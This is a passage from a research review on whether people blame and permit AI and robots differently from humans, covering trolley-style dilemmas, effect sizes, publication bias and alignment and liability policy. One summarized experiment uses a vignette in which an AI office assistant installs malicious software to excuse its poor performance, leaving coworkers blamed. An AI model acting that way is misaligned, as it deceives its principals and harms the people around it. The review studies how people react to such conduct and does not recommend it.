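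Hu and colleagues present it as a general rule that people react less strongly to unethical decisions by AI than by humans. They cite studies in which people were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist's prescription errors, less angry when an AI betrayed them in a game about money, and less punitive even when an AI set off a deadly bomb. They also cite research in Asia, Africa and America that found a difference in the same direction. But the rule can't be universal, given the results for life support and for cars with a single driver.

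The scenarios by Maninger and Shank are more mundane. The 18 in their second experiment include a robot referee that favours its team, a robot at a morgue that leaves its spare battery on a dead body to charge, and an automated personnel system that bans bright colours at work. The difference in blame described above was about 1.5 points on a 5-point scale. That corresponds to a *d* of roughly 1.1 if we ignore that each participant rated several scenarios, which is much larger than any difference in the mine experiments.

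Maninger and Shank also asked participants which moral norm, if any, each act had violated. When a human defied authority, participants identified the act as subversion in 56% of answers, compared with 21% when a machine did. For oppression, the figures were 53% and 34%. Participants identified harm, unfairness, betrayal and degradation about equally often for humans and machines. This is some evidence that people apply different norms to machines, though these norms concern hierarchy, not sacrificing one person for several.

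Fairness is a partial exception to the leniency. When Maninger and Shank adjusted for participants' beliefs about the agent and the act, machines received slightly more blame than humans for acting unfairly. This tentatively suggests that people who are less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person may still hold it to the same norm of fairness, or even a stricter one, but make allowance for its lack of prejudice.

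### When one AI misbehaves

Leniency towards a particular machine doesn't always extend to machines in general. Manoli and colleagues tested this with a story about a human or AI office assistant. In one version, the assistant installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers get into trouble for their poor performance. In the other, it installs ordinary software and nothing much happens. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

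The first experiment had 720 participants and the second had 684. In the second, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions about the group were about all AIs or all humans instead of all assistants.

| Group | Rating after ordinary behaviour (1–7) | Rating after misconduct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
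| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One bad assistant damaged the reputation of other assistants whether it was human or AI, and the two effects did not differ significantly (p = .07). But Ezal's misconduct made people think worse of all AIs (*d* of about 0.8) and had practically no effect on their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much more similar to one another than humans are. They cite similar findings by Longoni and colleagues, whose 13 experiments showed that a mistake by an AI in a welfare programme counted against other AIs more than a human's mistake counted against other humans.

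"Double standard" is perhaps too strong. Even after reading about the malicious AI, people rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They have met thousands of humans and already had a fairly low opinion of them, so one dishonest office worker shouldn't change it much. Someone who knows little about AIs could reasonably change their opinion more after a single example, while applying the same standard to both.

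In both experiments, people judged the misbehaving AI itself slightly less harshly than the misbehaving human. Manoli and colleagues write that misconduct in the first experiment worsened ratings of the chatbot more than ratings of the human, but in their averages, ratings worsened by 1.90 points for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human. People can therefore judge an AI less harshly than a human for the same act and still think worse of other AIs because of it.

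### Should a machine decide at all?

The studies discussed so far concern what an agent did. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked instead whether the agent should be making the decision. Participants rated on a 5-point scale whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make such decisions, whether that agent should make them, and whether someone should forbid the agent from making them. The table covers five of the paper's nine studies.

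| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death on the road | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.6 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.8 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.6 |

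These differences are large, and they persist even when the machine's decision turns out well. In another missile experiment, a successful strike made both the human and the computer more acceptable as decision-makers, but the gap between them did not change significantly. Some of the descriptions were not neutral, since they said that the computer had no compassion and the human had plenty, but the aversion remained when Bigman and Gray dropped that wording.

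People's reluctance to let a computer make medical decisions was hard to reduce. Giving the computer an emotional voice made people think it had more feeling, but they didn't think it had more of a right to decide. When participants had to choose between a doctor and a computer, both with a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer had a 95% success rate, 72% chose it. But when each participant read about only one of them, the higher success rate made no significant difference.

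In another study with 100 people, 64 chose a doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. This looks more favourable to AI advice than the life-support experiments, where approval fell if an AI had advised the human, but the questions differ. People may welcome a computer's help with a future decision and still feel uneasy when a physician ends a life on its recommendation.

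Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to machines' perceived lack of mind, based on mediation analyses. This explanation calls for caution because participants credited the decider with more mind after the missile strike succeeded than after it killed four children (2.89 against 2.56 on a 5-point scale). The outcome probably affected their view of the decider, and may have done so in the groundwater story too.

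The aversion concerns who may decide, and it is compatible with any norm about what the decision should be. Someone could think that a robot should not control the mine's trains, but that if it does, it should save the four miners, just as a repairman should. Hu and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray among their evidence that people react less strongly to wrongdoing by AI, but Bigman and Gray's study didn't measure that. A person can strongly oppose letting computers decide on parole and then blame the government, not the computer, when a decision goes wrong.

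The aversion may contribute to the life-support result, although Laakasuo and colleagues treat the two as separate effects. They point out that a dislike of machines as decision-makers should affect every decision a machine makes. But people may not see leaving Andy's life support on as much of a decision, because nothing changes. If so, they could object to machines making life-and-death decisions in general and still rate the robot lower only when it switches the life support off.

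### Why does the direction change?

At least three explanations are plausible. People may judge machines more harshly in dilemmas, where they sympathize with a struggling human, and humans more harshly for plain wrongdoing, where the human has bad motives and no excuse. They may judge machines more harshly for errors, because they expect machines to be reliable, and humans more harshly for deliberate harm. Or they may judge a machine leniently whenever they can blame someone else. The table compares these explanations with the findings.

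| Situation | Judged more harshly | Dilemma? | Error or choice? | Who else could people blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the mine stands by | Robot, probably | Yes | Choice | Nobody in the story |
| Doctor switches off life support (Laakasuo and colleagues) | Robot | Yes | Choice | Nobody in the basic story |
| Car with one driver crashes (Hong) | Machine | No | Error | The carmaker |
| Both drivers of a shared car make mistakes (Awad and colleagues) | Human | No | Error | The other driver |
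| Pharmacist makes a prescription error | Human | No | Error | The pharmacy |
| Manager or algorithm discriminates (Hu and colleagues) | Human | No | Choice, or learned bias | The employer |
| Agent commits an everyday wrong (Maninger and Shank) | Human | No | Mostly choice for humans, less so for machines | The owner or maker |

The distinction between error and choice explains the results least well. It fits the car with one driver and the plain wrongs, but in both dilemmas people are harder on the machine for a choice, and with the pharmacist and the shared car they are harder on the human for an error. Stuart and Kneer also found that an agent's knowing about the pollution made the act seem worse to a similar degree for humans and robots, which counts against the distinction. It is also hard to apply, because the same act looks more like a choice when a human does it, as it did to Maninger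 and Shank's participants.

The distinction between dilemmas and plain wrongdoing fits the results much better, with the car with one driver as the only exception. But it doesn't predict *which* decision people will hold against the machine, which is standing by in the mine case and intervening in the hospital case. Sympathy for a human who can't bring himself to kill could explain the mine result, but it should also make people more lenient towards a doctor who leaves Andy's life support on, and they weren't.

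Having somebody else to blame would explain the same cases equally well, because the two dilemmas in the table happen to be the stories with nobody else in them. This explanation also has more direct support. McManus and colleagues found that people shifted blame to manufacturers and executives, and Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent reduces blame for another. The other party apparently has to be at fault, since Awad and colleagues' participants still blamed a machine when it alone had made a mistake. That may be why Hong's participants blamed the self-driving car, if nothing in the story suggested that the carmaker had been careless. But nothing suggested that the maker of the rude kiosk had been careless either.

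The drone strike doesn't help separate these two explanations, because the commanders' approval seems to have excused the human pilot more than the machine. A better test would add to the mine scenario a safety manager who ignored a warning about the brakes. If people blame the robot more than the repairman for standing by only because nobody else is there to blame, the robot's extra blame should shrink. If they blame it more because they sympathize with the repairman, the extra blame should stay the same, since the manager's negligence doesn't make it easier to flip the switch.

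Even a successful test would not explain the hospital result, because having someone else to blame can explain how much people blame a machine but not whether they approve of its decision. Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether the decision was right, Hu and colleagues combined judgment with anger and willingness to act, and most of the driving studies asked about blame. Some of the reversals may therefore come from differences in the questions rather than the domains. People who disapprove of a robot doctor for switching off Andy's life support might, if asked, put most of the blame on the hospital that allowed it to.

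## How large are the effects, and are they inflated?

The usual way to estimate the size of an effect is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Nobody appears to have published one on whether people blame humans and machines differently or permit them to do different things. Several meta-analyses cover related questions, but their averages don't answer these two.

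### What the nearest syntheses measure

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) come closest to an overall estimate in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well, and combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. On average, people attributed less responsibility to the artificial partner than to the human (Hedges' *g* = 0.51, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.72). This is a medium-sized difference, since Hedges' *g* is read on the same scale as Cohen's *d* and only adds a correction for small samples.

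The average responsibility result doesn't show how people judge the robot in the mine. It is based on only 12 studies, and it covers credit for good outcomes as well as blame for bad ones. Zhou and colleagues also excluded studies in which participants merely observe somebody else, as they do when they read about a repairman at a switch. The average measures how much responsibility each partner gets overall, so at best it corresponds to a main effect of agent type, and it has no bearing on the human-robot asymmetry.

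The 12 studies also produced inconsistent results. An estimated 82% of the variation between them (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so the average describes few individual studies well. A rough prediction interval, calculated from the published figures, suggests that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between 1.2 standard deviations less responsibility for the machine and 0.2 more.

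One source of the disagreement is whether participants imagined the interaction or took part in it. In the nine studies where they only imagined it, the difference was 0.63. In the three where they interacted in real time, it was 0.19, with an interval that included zero. Since the mine experiments all use imagined scenarios, people might distinguish less between a real robot and a real repairman than these experiments suggest. But three studies are very few, and they took place in a laboratory while the other nine ran online, so the setting could explain the gap instead.

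Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) come closer to this subject in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*. They reviewed 36 studies to find out what makes people see a machine as a moral agent, such as humanlike behaviour or a military setting. They concluded that people grant machines a "partial" moral agency. Few of the studies measured perceived moral agency directly, so they treated blame as one sign of it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help estimate how much more or less people blame a machine than a human.

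The largest syntheses concern customers. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) analysed 943 effect sizes on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms, and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of another meta-analysis of consumers' responses to AI, covers 440 effect sizes from about 76,000 people. The average difference between responses to AI and to humans is small (*d* = −0.21), with a narrow confidence interval (−0.29 to −0.14). But the prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new study could find a large aversion to AI or a fairly large preference for it.

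The consumer data also suggest two reasons to be careful with old results. The difference was 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 but only 0.12 from 2020 onwards, so people may have got used to AI. There was also practically no difference when the human in the comparison was not an expert. These data aren't about moral judgment, but if attitudes to machines can change that much in a few years, a failure to repeat a 2015 result doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

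### Pooling the two permission results

The calculation below is a very small meta-analysis, done for this report in the absence of a proper one. It uses the share of people who permitted the agent to switch the mine train in the 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues and in the much larger one by Chen and Xie.

The standard error of a difference between two percentages depends on the percentages (*p*) and the number of people in each group (*n*):

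SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

Each study then gets a weight of 1/SE², so a study with half the standard error counts four times as much.

| Experiment | Robot minus human (points) | Readers per agent | Standard error (points) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | About 78 | 7.2 | 24% |
| 2026 | 0 | About 250 | 4.1 | 76% |

The weighted average is 0.24 × 13 + 0.76 × 0, or about 3 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 10. If 100 people judged each agent, about three more would permit the robot to switch the train than would permit the repairman. The data are also compatible with no difference, or with a difference of up to 10 points. If we replace the 2015 figure with the smaller one from Komatsu and colleagues' reanalysis of the answers, the average falls below 2 points.

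This method assumes that both experiments measured the same underlying difference, which may not be true. Their results are 13 points apart, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. A model that allows the true difference to vary between experiments gives an average of 5 points, with an interval from −7 to 18. The interval is so wide because two studies are too few to show how much the true difference varies.

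The wording of the question may affect the size of the difference. Chen and Xie say their questions asked about directing the train "toward the single miner". In Malle and Scheutz's first 2016 experiment, which used almost the same phrase, the blame asymmetry was zero. Nobody seems to have tested whether the phrase also affects judgments of permission. If it does, Chen and Xie's 2026 result, which carries three quarters of the weight in the pooled estimate, may underestimate the difference that neutral wording would produce.

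### What a significant blame result is worth

For blame, the main problem is the size of the experiments. How many participants a study needs depends on how much individual ratings vary. Anyone who knows the group averages and sizes can calculate this variation from the published *F* value, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. For the first 2015 experiment, the standard deviation is about 38 points on the 100-point scale, somewhat more than the 30 points assumed in most of the rough calculations above.

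The standard error of the asymmetry is 2*s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of readers per version. With 40 readers per version, it is about 12 points. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, the true asymmetry has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The asymmetry in that experiment was 16 points, so the required number is

*n* = (2.8 × 2 × 38 / 16)² ≈ 177

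That is about 180 people per version, or a little over 700 in all. The experiment had about 40 per version.

Low power makes it easy to miss a real effect, and it also inflates the effects that researchers do find. With 40 readers per version, an estimate has to reach about 24 points to be significant. If the true asymmetry is 16 points, an experiment of that size can produce a significant result only by overestimating the asymmetry. The next table, also an original calculation, shows how large the overestimate is.

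| True asymmetry (points) | Chance of a significant result with 40 readers per version | Average estimate among significant results | Readers per version needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 30 | 450 |
| 16 | 27% | 31 | 180 |
| 25 | 55% | 34 | 73 |
| 37 | 87% | 40 | 33 |

Significant results from an experiment of this size average 30-odd points whether the true asymmetry is 10 points or 25. A significant asymmetry of around 30 points is therefore decent evidence that the true asymmetry is above zero, but weak evidence of its size. The most striking figures from the mine story, 37 points in 2015 and 27.5 in 2016, are about what we would expect if the true value were well under 20.

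### Are negative results missing?

The distortion does the most harm if researchers publish only their significant results. The average published effect is then too high, and adding more small studies doesn't correct it. If there were such publication bias, the published studies would contain more significant results than their sample sizes can explain.

Eight comparisons in papers by Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors can be used to check for inflation: the two experiments from 2015, four comparisons from 2016 (leaving out the wording that emphasized the victim) and two experiments from 2021. Three of the eight found a significant asymmetry in blame on a two-sided test. If the true asymmetry is 12 points, within the range of 10 to 15 that the American experiments suggest, we would expect an average of 2.8 significant results with these sample sizes.

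So there is no sign of an excess of significant results. This is mildly reassuring, but eight comparisons are a weak test, and the answer depends on the assumed effect. If the true asymmetry were only 5 points, we would expect about one significant result, and three would look suspicious. The check can't distinguish a moderate effect that researchers reported fairly from a small one that they reported selectively.

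Many results took years to be published. In 2016 Malle and Scheutz mentioned other studies from their laboratory that usually showed no asymmetry in wrongness, or only a weak one. Malle's slides from around 2019, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, presented results from a series of mine studies numbered up to ten, from a paper still "in preparation". The *Cognition* article with thirteen studies came out in 2025. For most of a decade, anyone who relied on the published literature saw only part of the evidence, and the unpublished part was apparently less favourable to the original claim about wrongness. But the researchers were probably not burying negative results, since they eventually published a large set of studies with a conclusion that contradicts their own earlier one.

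The estimates have also tended to shrink. On the slides, the asymmetry had a *d* of 0.32, and the extra blame for a robot that stood by had a *d* of at least 0.60. Komatsu and colleagues later reported an average asymmetry of 0.25 from the American studies, and their own American participants gave the robot 0.24 standard deviations more blame for standing by. For wrongness, the asymmetry fell from 51 percentage points in 2015 to about 11 in later experiments. This usually happens when a small study with a dramatic result attracts attention and larger ones follow. It doesn't require misconduct, because nobody would have built a research programme on the first experiment if it had found nothing.

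### Many ways to analyse the same data

Researchers can also inflate an effect by choosing among analyses after seeing the data. The first 2016 experiment had two outcomes (wrongness and blame), three machines to compare with the human, two wordings, two picture formats and two grounds for excluding participants. A researcher could analyze either wording or both combined, either format or both combined, and apply either exclusion rule, both or neither. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 ways to compare a machine with the human. Malle and Scheutz ran only a fraction of these, and the results overlap heavily. Still, with that many options, some would probably be statistically significant even if people judged all four agents identically.

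The unexpected effect of the number of pictures on wrongness judgments in this experiment shows how much the exclusions can matter. Its p-value changed with the exclusion rule:

| Participants left out | p-value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | .02 |
| Those who rejected machines as targets of wrongness judgments (33) | .018 |
| Those who failed both attention checks (15) | .058 |
| Both groups | .049 |

Dropping 15 of more than 600 people pushed the result past the usual threshold, and dropping another group brought it back. A stricter rule would exclude the roughly one quarter of participants who failed one of the two checks. Malle and Scheutz deserve credit for reporting all four values, because readers could not have known how fragile the result was from only one.

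Preregistration solves most of this problem. Chen and Xie preregistered their experiment, and Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered all eight of their experiments on life support, but Malle and Scheutz do not mention preregistration in their 2016 description of their methods. Komatsu and colleagues say that participants in their first experiment also answered exploratory questions that are not reported in the paper. This omission is common and they disclose it, but readers can't tell how many outcomes the researchers examined.

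One p-value in the third 2016 experiment is given as .031, but a two-sided test gives .06. If Malle and Scheutz used a one-sided test, that is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but they should have said so and used one-sided tests throughout. The p-value of .08 for the illustrated version in the same experiment is two-sided. The mismatch looks like an isolated slip, since the exact p-values given for seven other F values in the paper all match, but it turned a marginal result into a significant one.

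The strongest evidence against deliberate inflation is that Malle and Scheutz fully described the second 2016 experiment, the largest of the three, which failed to find the asymmetry. They cited new standards of transparency, and they called the asymmetry "relatively small" and therefore prone to occasional failures to replicate. However, they wrote in the abstract that "in three studies we found further evidence" for the asymmetry, while in the discussion they claimed it for two of the three, so anyone who read only the abstract would not have learned of the failure.

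### Larger in the retelling

Some of the inflation came from how other researchers later summarized the 2015 experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that people "expected robots to pull the lever". According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people expect AI agents to make utilitarian choices and possibly even oblige them to. But the norm question in 2015 was only about what was permissible, and even there the answers for robots and humans did not differ significantly.

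In their introduction, Chen and Xie cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people expect more utilitarian choices from AI than from humans. In their background section, they cite it among the evidence that people's expectations of the two converge when the victim's death is a side effect. Both citations have some basis, since the paper's title claims different norms but its permission data show at most a weak difference.

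In 2016, Malle and Scheutz themselves described the earlier finding as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action. But in the second 2015 experiment, people blamed both the robot and the human more for switching the train than for not switching it, and only the size of that gap differed between the two. The version in which the order reverses is more dramatic and easier to remember, and it is probably the one most people have heard.

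### Why a funnel plot would not settle it

Meta-analysts often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true value, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. Egger's test is a statistical check for this asymmetry. Zhou and colleagues used both methods and found minimal risk of publication bias.

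Both methods work best when all the studies estimate roughly the same effect, and here they clearly don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people blame machines 0.3 standard deviations more than humans in dilemmas and 0.5 less for plain wrongdoing. If the dilemma studies are small and the wrongdoing studies large, the funnel will be lopsided even though no study is missing. A meta-analyst who adjusted for missing studies would be mistaking a difference between topics for publication bias.

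The opposite error, missing publication bias that exists, is at least as likely. In this field a result is interesting whether people blame the machine more or less than a human, but editors may find a null result dull. If null results go unpublished, they disappear from the middle of the funnel and leave both sides equally full. The plot would then look symmetrical and Egger's test would not detect the bias, even though the published studies exaggerated differences in both directions.

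The result from Zhou and colleagues is therefore only modestly reassuring, even about responsibility, because their 12 studies had high heterogeneity and they searched only peer-reviewed work in English. For the mine story, it would make more sense to collect every experiment that used the same questions, published or not, and combine the raw data under one exclusion rule.

### One story cannot stand for all dilemmas

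A larger problem is that researchers want to know how people judge machines in moral dilemmas generally, but they have mostly varied the participants and kept the same story. Adding participants makes the estimate of the asymmetry in the mine story more precise, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether another story would give the same answer.

The mathematics is simple. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true asymmetry from one dilemma to another, *k* the number of dilemmas in a study and *n* the total number of readers for each combination of agent and decision. The standard error for dilemmas in general is then

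SE = √( τ²/*k* + 4*s*²/*n* )

Adding readers shrinks only the second term. Suppose τ is 15 points, which is an assumption but not an extravagant one, given that the asymmetry is positive in the mine and was negative by a similar amount in the drone strike. With *s* at 38 points, the formula gives these results:

| Design | Approximate 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| One story, 700 people | ±31 |
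| One story, 10,000 people | ±30 |
| Twenty stories, 700 people in all | ±13 |

Recruiting 9,300 more people for the same story would barely reduce the margin of error, but spreading the original 700 people over twenty stories would cut it by more than half, even though only about nine people would read each version of each story.

The mine studies aren't the only ones that test many people on very few dilemmas. Sundvall and colleagues ran eight experiments with 3,752 people, but all eight concerned a boating accident. Most of the eight experiments on life support concerned the same coma patient.

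Small changes within a story can matter too. Malle's slides include an experiment in which the robot "struggles with the difficult decision." With this wording, the extra blame for a robot that stood by fell from a *d* of about 0.60 to 0.25. This supports the idea that people blame the repairman less because they can imagine his struggle, although the slides show neither the sample size nor a test of the reduction. If a sentence or so of text may remove more than half of the effect, two laboratories could each write a sensible version of the mine story and get quite different answers.

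A few researchers have sampled stories more widely. Hidalgo and colleagues wrote more than 80, Dawtry and Callan 24, and Maninger and Shank 18 for their second experiment. These collections are much better suited to general claims about how harshly people judge machines. But most of the stories describe a single act, so they can't show whether people would have judged the machine differently for *not* acting. To measure the asymmetry across dilemmas, researchers would need perhaps twenty stories, each with human and machine versions of both acting and not acting, and an analysis that treats both the stories and the participants as samples.

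## What can alignment and policy arguments take from this?

Designers and lawmakers might conclude from these experiments that machines should sacrifice one person to save several, because people expect it, or that AI should follow the norms people have for machines rather than the ones they have for humans. They might also conclude that machines should explain themselves, because people will blame them for doing nothing, and that the law should make developers liable, because otherwise people may blame the machine instead of the company. But the experiments show only what participants thought, not what anyone should do. Each conclusion therefore needs a reason to act on people's opinions, as well as good evidence of what those opinions are.

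### Building machines to make the sacrifice

In 2015 Malle and colleagues claimed only that research like theirs could help guide the design of social robots. Scheutz and Malle give the example of a self-driving car that has to choose between hitting a pedestrian, endangering the person inside it and crashing into oncoming traffic. Although the car wasn't built as a weapon, any of these choices may kill someone, so it would help designers to know which ones ordinary people find acceptable.

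The mine story offers little support for the bolder argument that designers should build in the sacrifice because people expect it of machines in particular. Among Chen and Xie's participants, 79% thought the robot should divert the train, and 73% thought the repairman should. Most of the support is for saving the four miners, whether a robot or a human makes the decision.

The 79% is also the wrong figure for designers, who decide in advance what the robot will do. Only 65% of participants thought the engineers should program it to divert the train. This is still a clear majority (95% interval about 59% to 71%), and a company that makes railway control systems could reasonably cite it. But it doesn't justify a general rule of saving the most lives, because Sundvall and colleagues' participants preferred a robot that rescued one innocent person to one that rescued two guilty people.

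The word "expect" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people think a machine *should* make the sacrifice, or only that they predict it *will*. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. Participants predicted that AI would make utilitarian decisions, meaning decisions that aim at the greatest total good, but that didn't make them trust an AI that recommends such decisions.

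In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read two dilemmas and advice from either two human experts or two AI systems. In one dilemma, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person, and in the other, someone can smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, while the other rejected it because killing is simply wrong.

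Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones (*d* of roughly 0.4, calculated from the reported statistics). They had less trust in advisers who recommended the sacrifice than in those who advised against it when the victim was used as a means, but more when the death was a side effect. This difference partly reflects participants' own opinions about the dilemmas. When Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants had less trust in advisers who recommended the sacrifice in both kinds of dilemma.

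If people wanted machines to be utilitarian, they should hold utilitarian advice against an AI less than against a human. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was close to the threshold (p = .059), so a modest difference remains possible. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less inclined to expect to agree with the adviser next time than those who agreed with a human's. People may not want machines to make moral decisions at all, since Bigman and Gray's participants objected to this even when the decisions turned out well.

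### Human, machine or designer?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to allocate intensive-care beds and asks the public for guidance. It could ask how a doctor should allocate the beds, how an AI should, or how designers should program an AI to do it. Chen and Xie distinguish these as three possible targets for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

The norms for humans are the most familiar, but they may not suit a system that has no emotions and can process far more information than people can. The norms for AI could allow for those differences, for instance by holding a system to a higher standard if it is better at comparing outcomes, but someone would first have to work out what those norms are. The norms for designers fit the decision that the hospital and its supplier face. Chen and Xie warn that a system that follows the norms for AI may seem inappropriate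 to people once they learn it was deliberately programmed that way.

In the mine story, most participants favoured diverting the train whichever target they judged, at least in the United States. A designer who follows the majority will therefore build the same robot whichever target's norms they use. The argument for following the norms for machines assumes that the choice of target changes what the system should do, but here it does so only if the designer requires more than a simple majority. If a sacrifice needed 70% approval, the answers about the repairman and the robot would meet the threshold, but those about the engineers would not.

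In Japan, it might make a practical difference whether people are judging a human or a robot. Only a minority of Komatsu and colleagues' participants permitted the human to intervene in the chute story, while about half permitted the robot to. The case for separate norms is probably strongest for dividing scarce resources, where Kneer and Viehoff found that people want fairness from an AI more than from a human. A hospital would still need to know whether this preference holds when people judge what designers should program.

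Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by their outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues call a consequentialist philosophy. This idea doesn't imply that designers should build consequentialist machines either, because people can judge a machine by its results without wanting it to *reason* about results. Airline passengers, for example, care mainly that the autopilot lands the plane safely, and for that reason they may want it to follow fixed rules.

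LaCroix (2026) argues that anyone who asks whether a system is aligned has to say for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Answering "the norms for machines" is incomplete because it leaves out whose norms they are. Whose norms they are can matter more than whether the agent is a human or a machine. In the chute story, the gap between American and Japanese views of what a human may do was larger than the gap between human and robot in either country.

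The question about designers seems the best default, because it describes the choice somebody is actually making. But the evidence that it gets different answers comes from one American experiment with one dilemma, which is too little to show what the norms for designers are in general.

### Blame for doing nothing

Scheutz and Malle's advice that machines should communicate their justifications depends on two claims, that people blame a machine more than a human for not intervening and that an explanation would reduce the blame.

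The mine experiments give the first claim moderate support, but the claim doesn't hold for every dilemma. People blamed the human pilot more than the machine for cancelling the drone strike, and they disapproved of the robot doctor for switching life support off. A designer therefore can't assume that doing nothing is the choice that will need defending.

Hardly anyone has tested the second claim. The closest experiments involved a robot that struggled with its decision and an AI doctor whose method was easy to explain. They didn't give participants the machine's reason for holding back, which the argument requires.

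Even if such explanations lowered blame, that would be an odd reason to require them. A company that wants to reduce blame will choose whichever explanation sounds best, whether or not it describes how the machine reached its decision. Better reasons are that investigators need explanations to find faults, and people need them to challenge decisions that affect them. These reasons would hold even if people blamed humans and machines identically.

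An experiment could also test whether explanations improve people's judgments or only make them milder. Some participants would read that the robot stood by because its sensors suggested that the four miners could still jump clear. Others would read a fluent explanation that gave no real reason. If both explanations reduced blame equally, designers could use empty ones for public relations, and regulators should be wary of that.

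Explanations may matter more for the person who relies on a machine. Myers and Everett's participants said they would blame someone more for following an AI's moral advice than for following a human's. The effect was fairly small (*d* of about 0.2), but it suggests that "the AI told me to" is a poor excuse. A doctor or manager who follows such advice needs to be able to explain why it was good.

### Can companies hide behind their machines?

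In 2020 Stanford Medical Center gave priority COVID-19 vaccines to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders apologized and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Joo uses the case to show how people in charge might make AI a scapegoat. It isn't clear that the explanation fooled the residents, some of whom chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them".

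The worry assumes that people blame the company less because they blame the machine, but the evidence for this is weak. In Joo's scapegoating study, the company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and the company still received more blame than the AI. In studies by McManus and colleagues and by Kneer and Christen, people instead held the manufacturer or the commanding general more responsible when a machine took over from a human.

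Some apparent anger at machines may be anger at companies. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, reanalysed an experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash. Those who read about a human error rated the driver's blame at 7.42 out of 10 on average. Those who read about a machine error gave an average of 7.92, but they were rating "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the blame was for the software.

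A better reason for concern is that Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors often shifted fault to the victim or the user once the law ruled out finding the AI at fault. The greater danger may therefore be that the wrong person is blamed, rather than that the machine absorbs the blame. This supports laws that state clearly who is responsible. It doesn't show that the developer should be responsible, because the company in that study had deployed the system.

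The SAFE AI Act, a late-2026 discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Its supporters can argue that developers are often best placed to prevent the harm and that victims need someone who can pay. Neither argument depends on whom survey respondents blame.

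The experiments could still help legislators word such a law. Researchers could give half of a group of mock jurors an instruction that names the developer and the company using the system as parties who may be at fault, and give the other half a general instruction. If the first group assigned less fault to the victim, legislators would have a practical reason to name those parties in the law.

### Public opinion as moral evidence

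Even perfect evidence of what people think would not settle what designers should do. One reason to follow public opinion is legitimacy. A self-driving car can kill people who never agreed to its use, so it seems fair for them to have some say in how it behaves. But answering a survey isn't the same as having a say, because participants react to a paragraph about a mine without hearing opposing arguments.

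Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a broader objection in an article summarized in MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They examine crowdsourced opinions, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives a controversial output enough political legitimacy or good enough grounds for thinking it correct. This seems right about surveys on their own, but a legislature or citizens' panel could still use survey results as one kind of evidence and provide the legitimacy itself.

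Acceptance is a more practical reason. If a machine's decisions appal people, they may refuse to use it or vote to ban it, and then it can't save anybody. But making the decision that people favour doesn't guarantee acceptance. Myers and Everett's participants distrusted AI advisers even after the adjustment for agreement. Since acceptance depends on more than which decision people think is right, designers should also ask whether people want the machine to decide.

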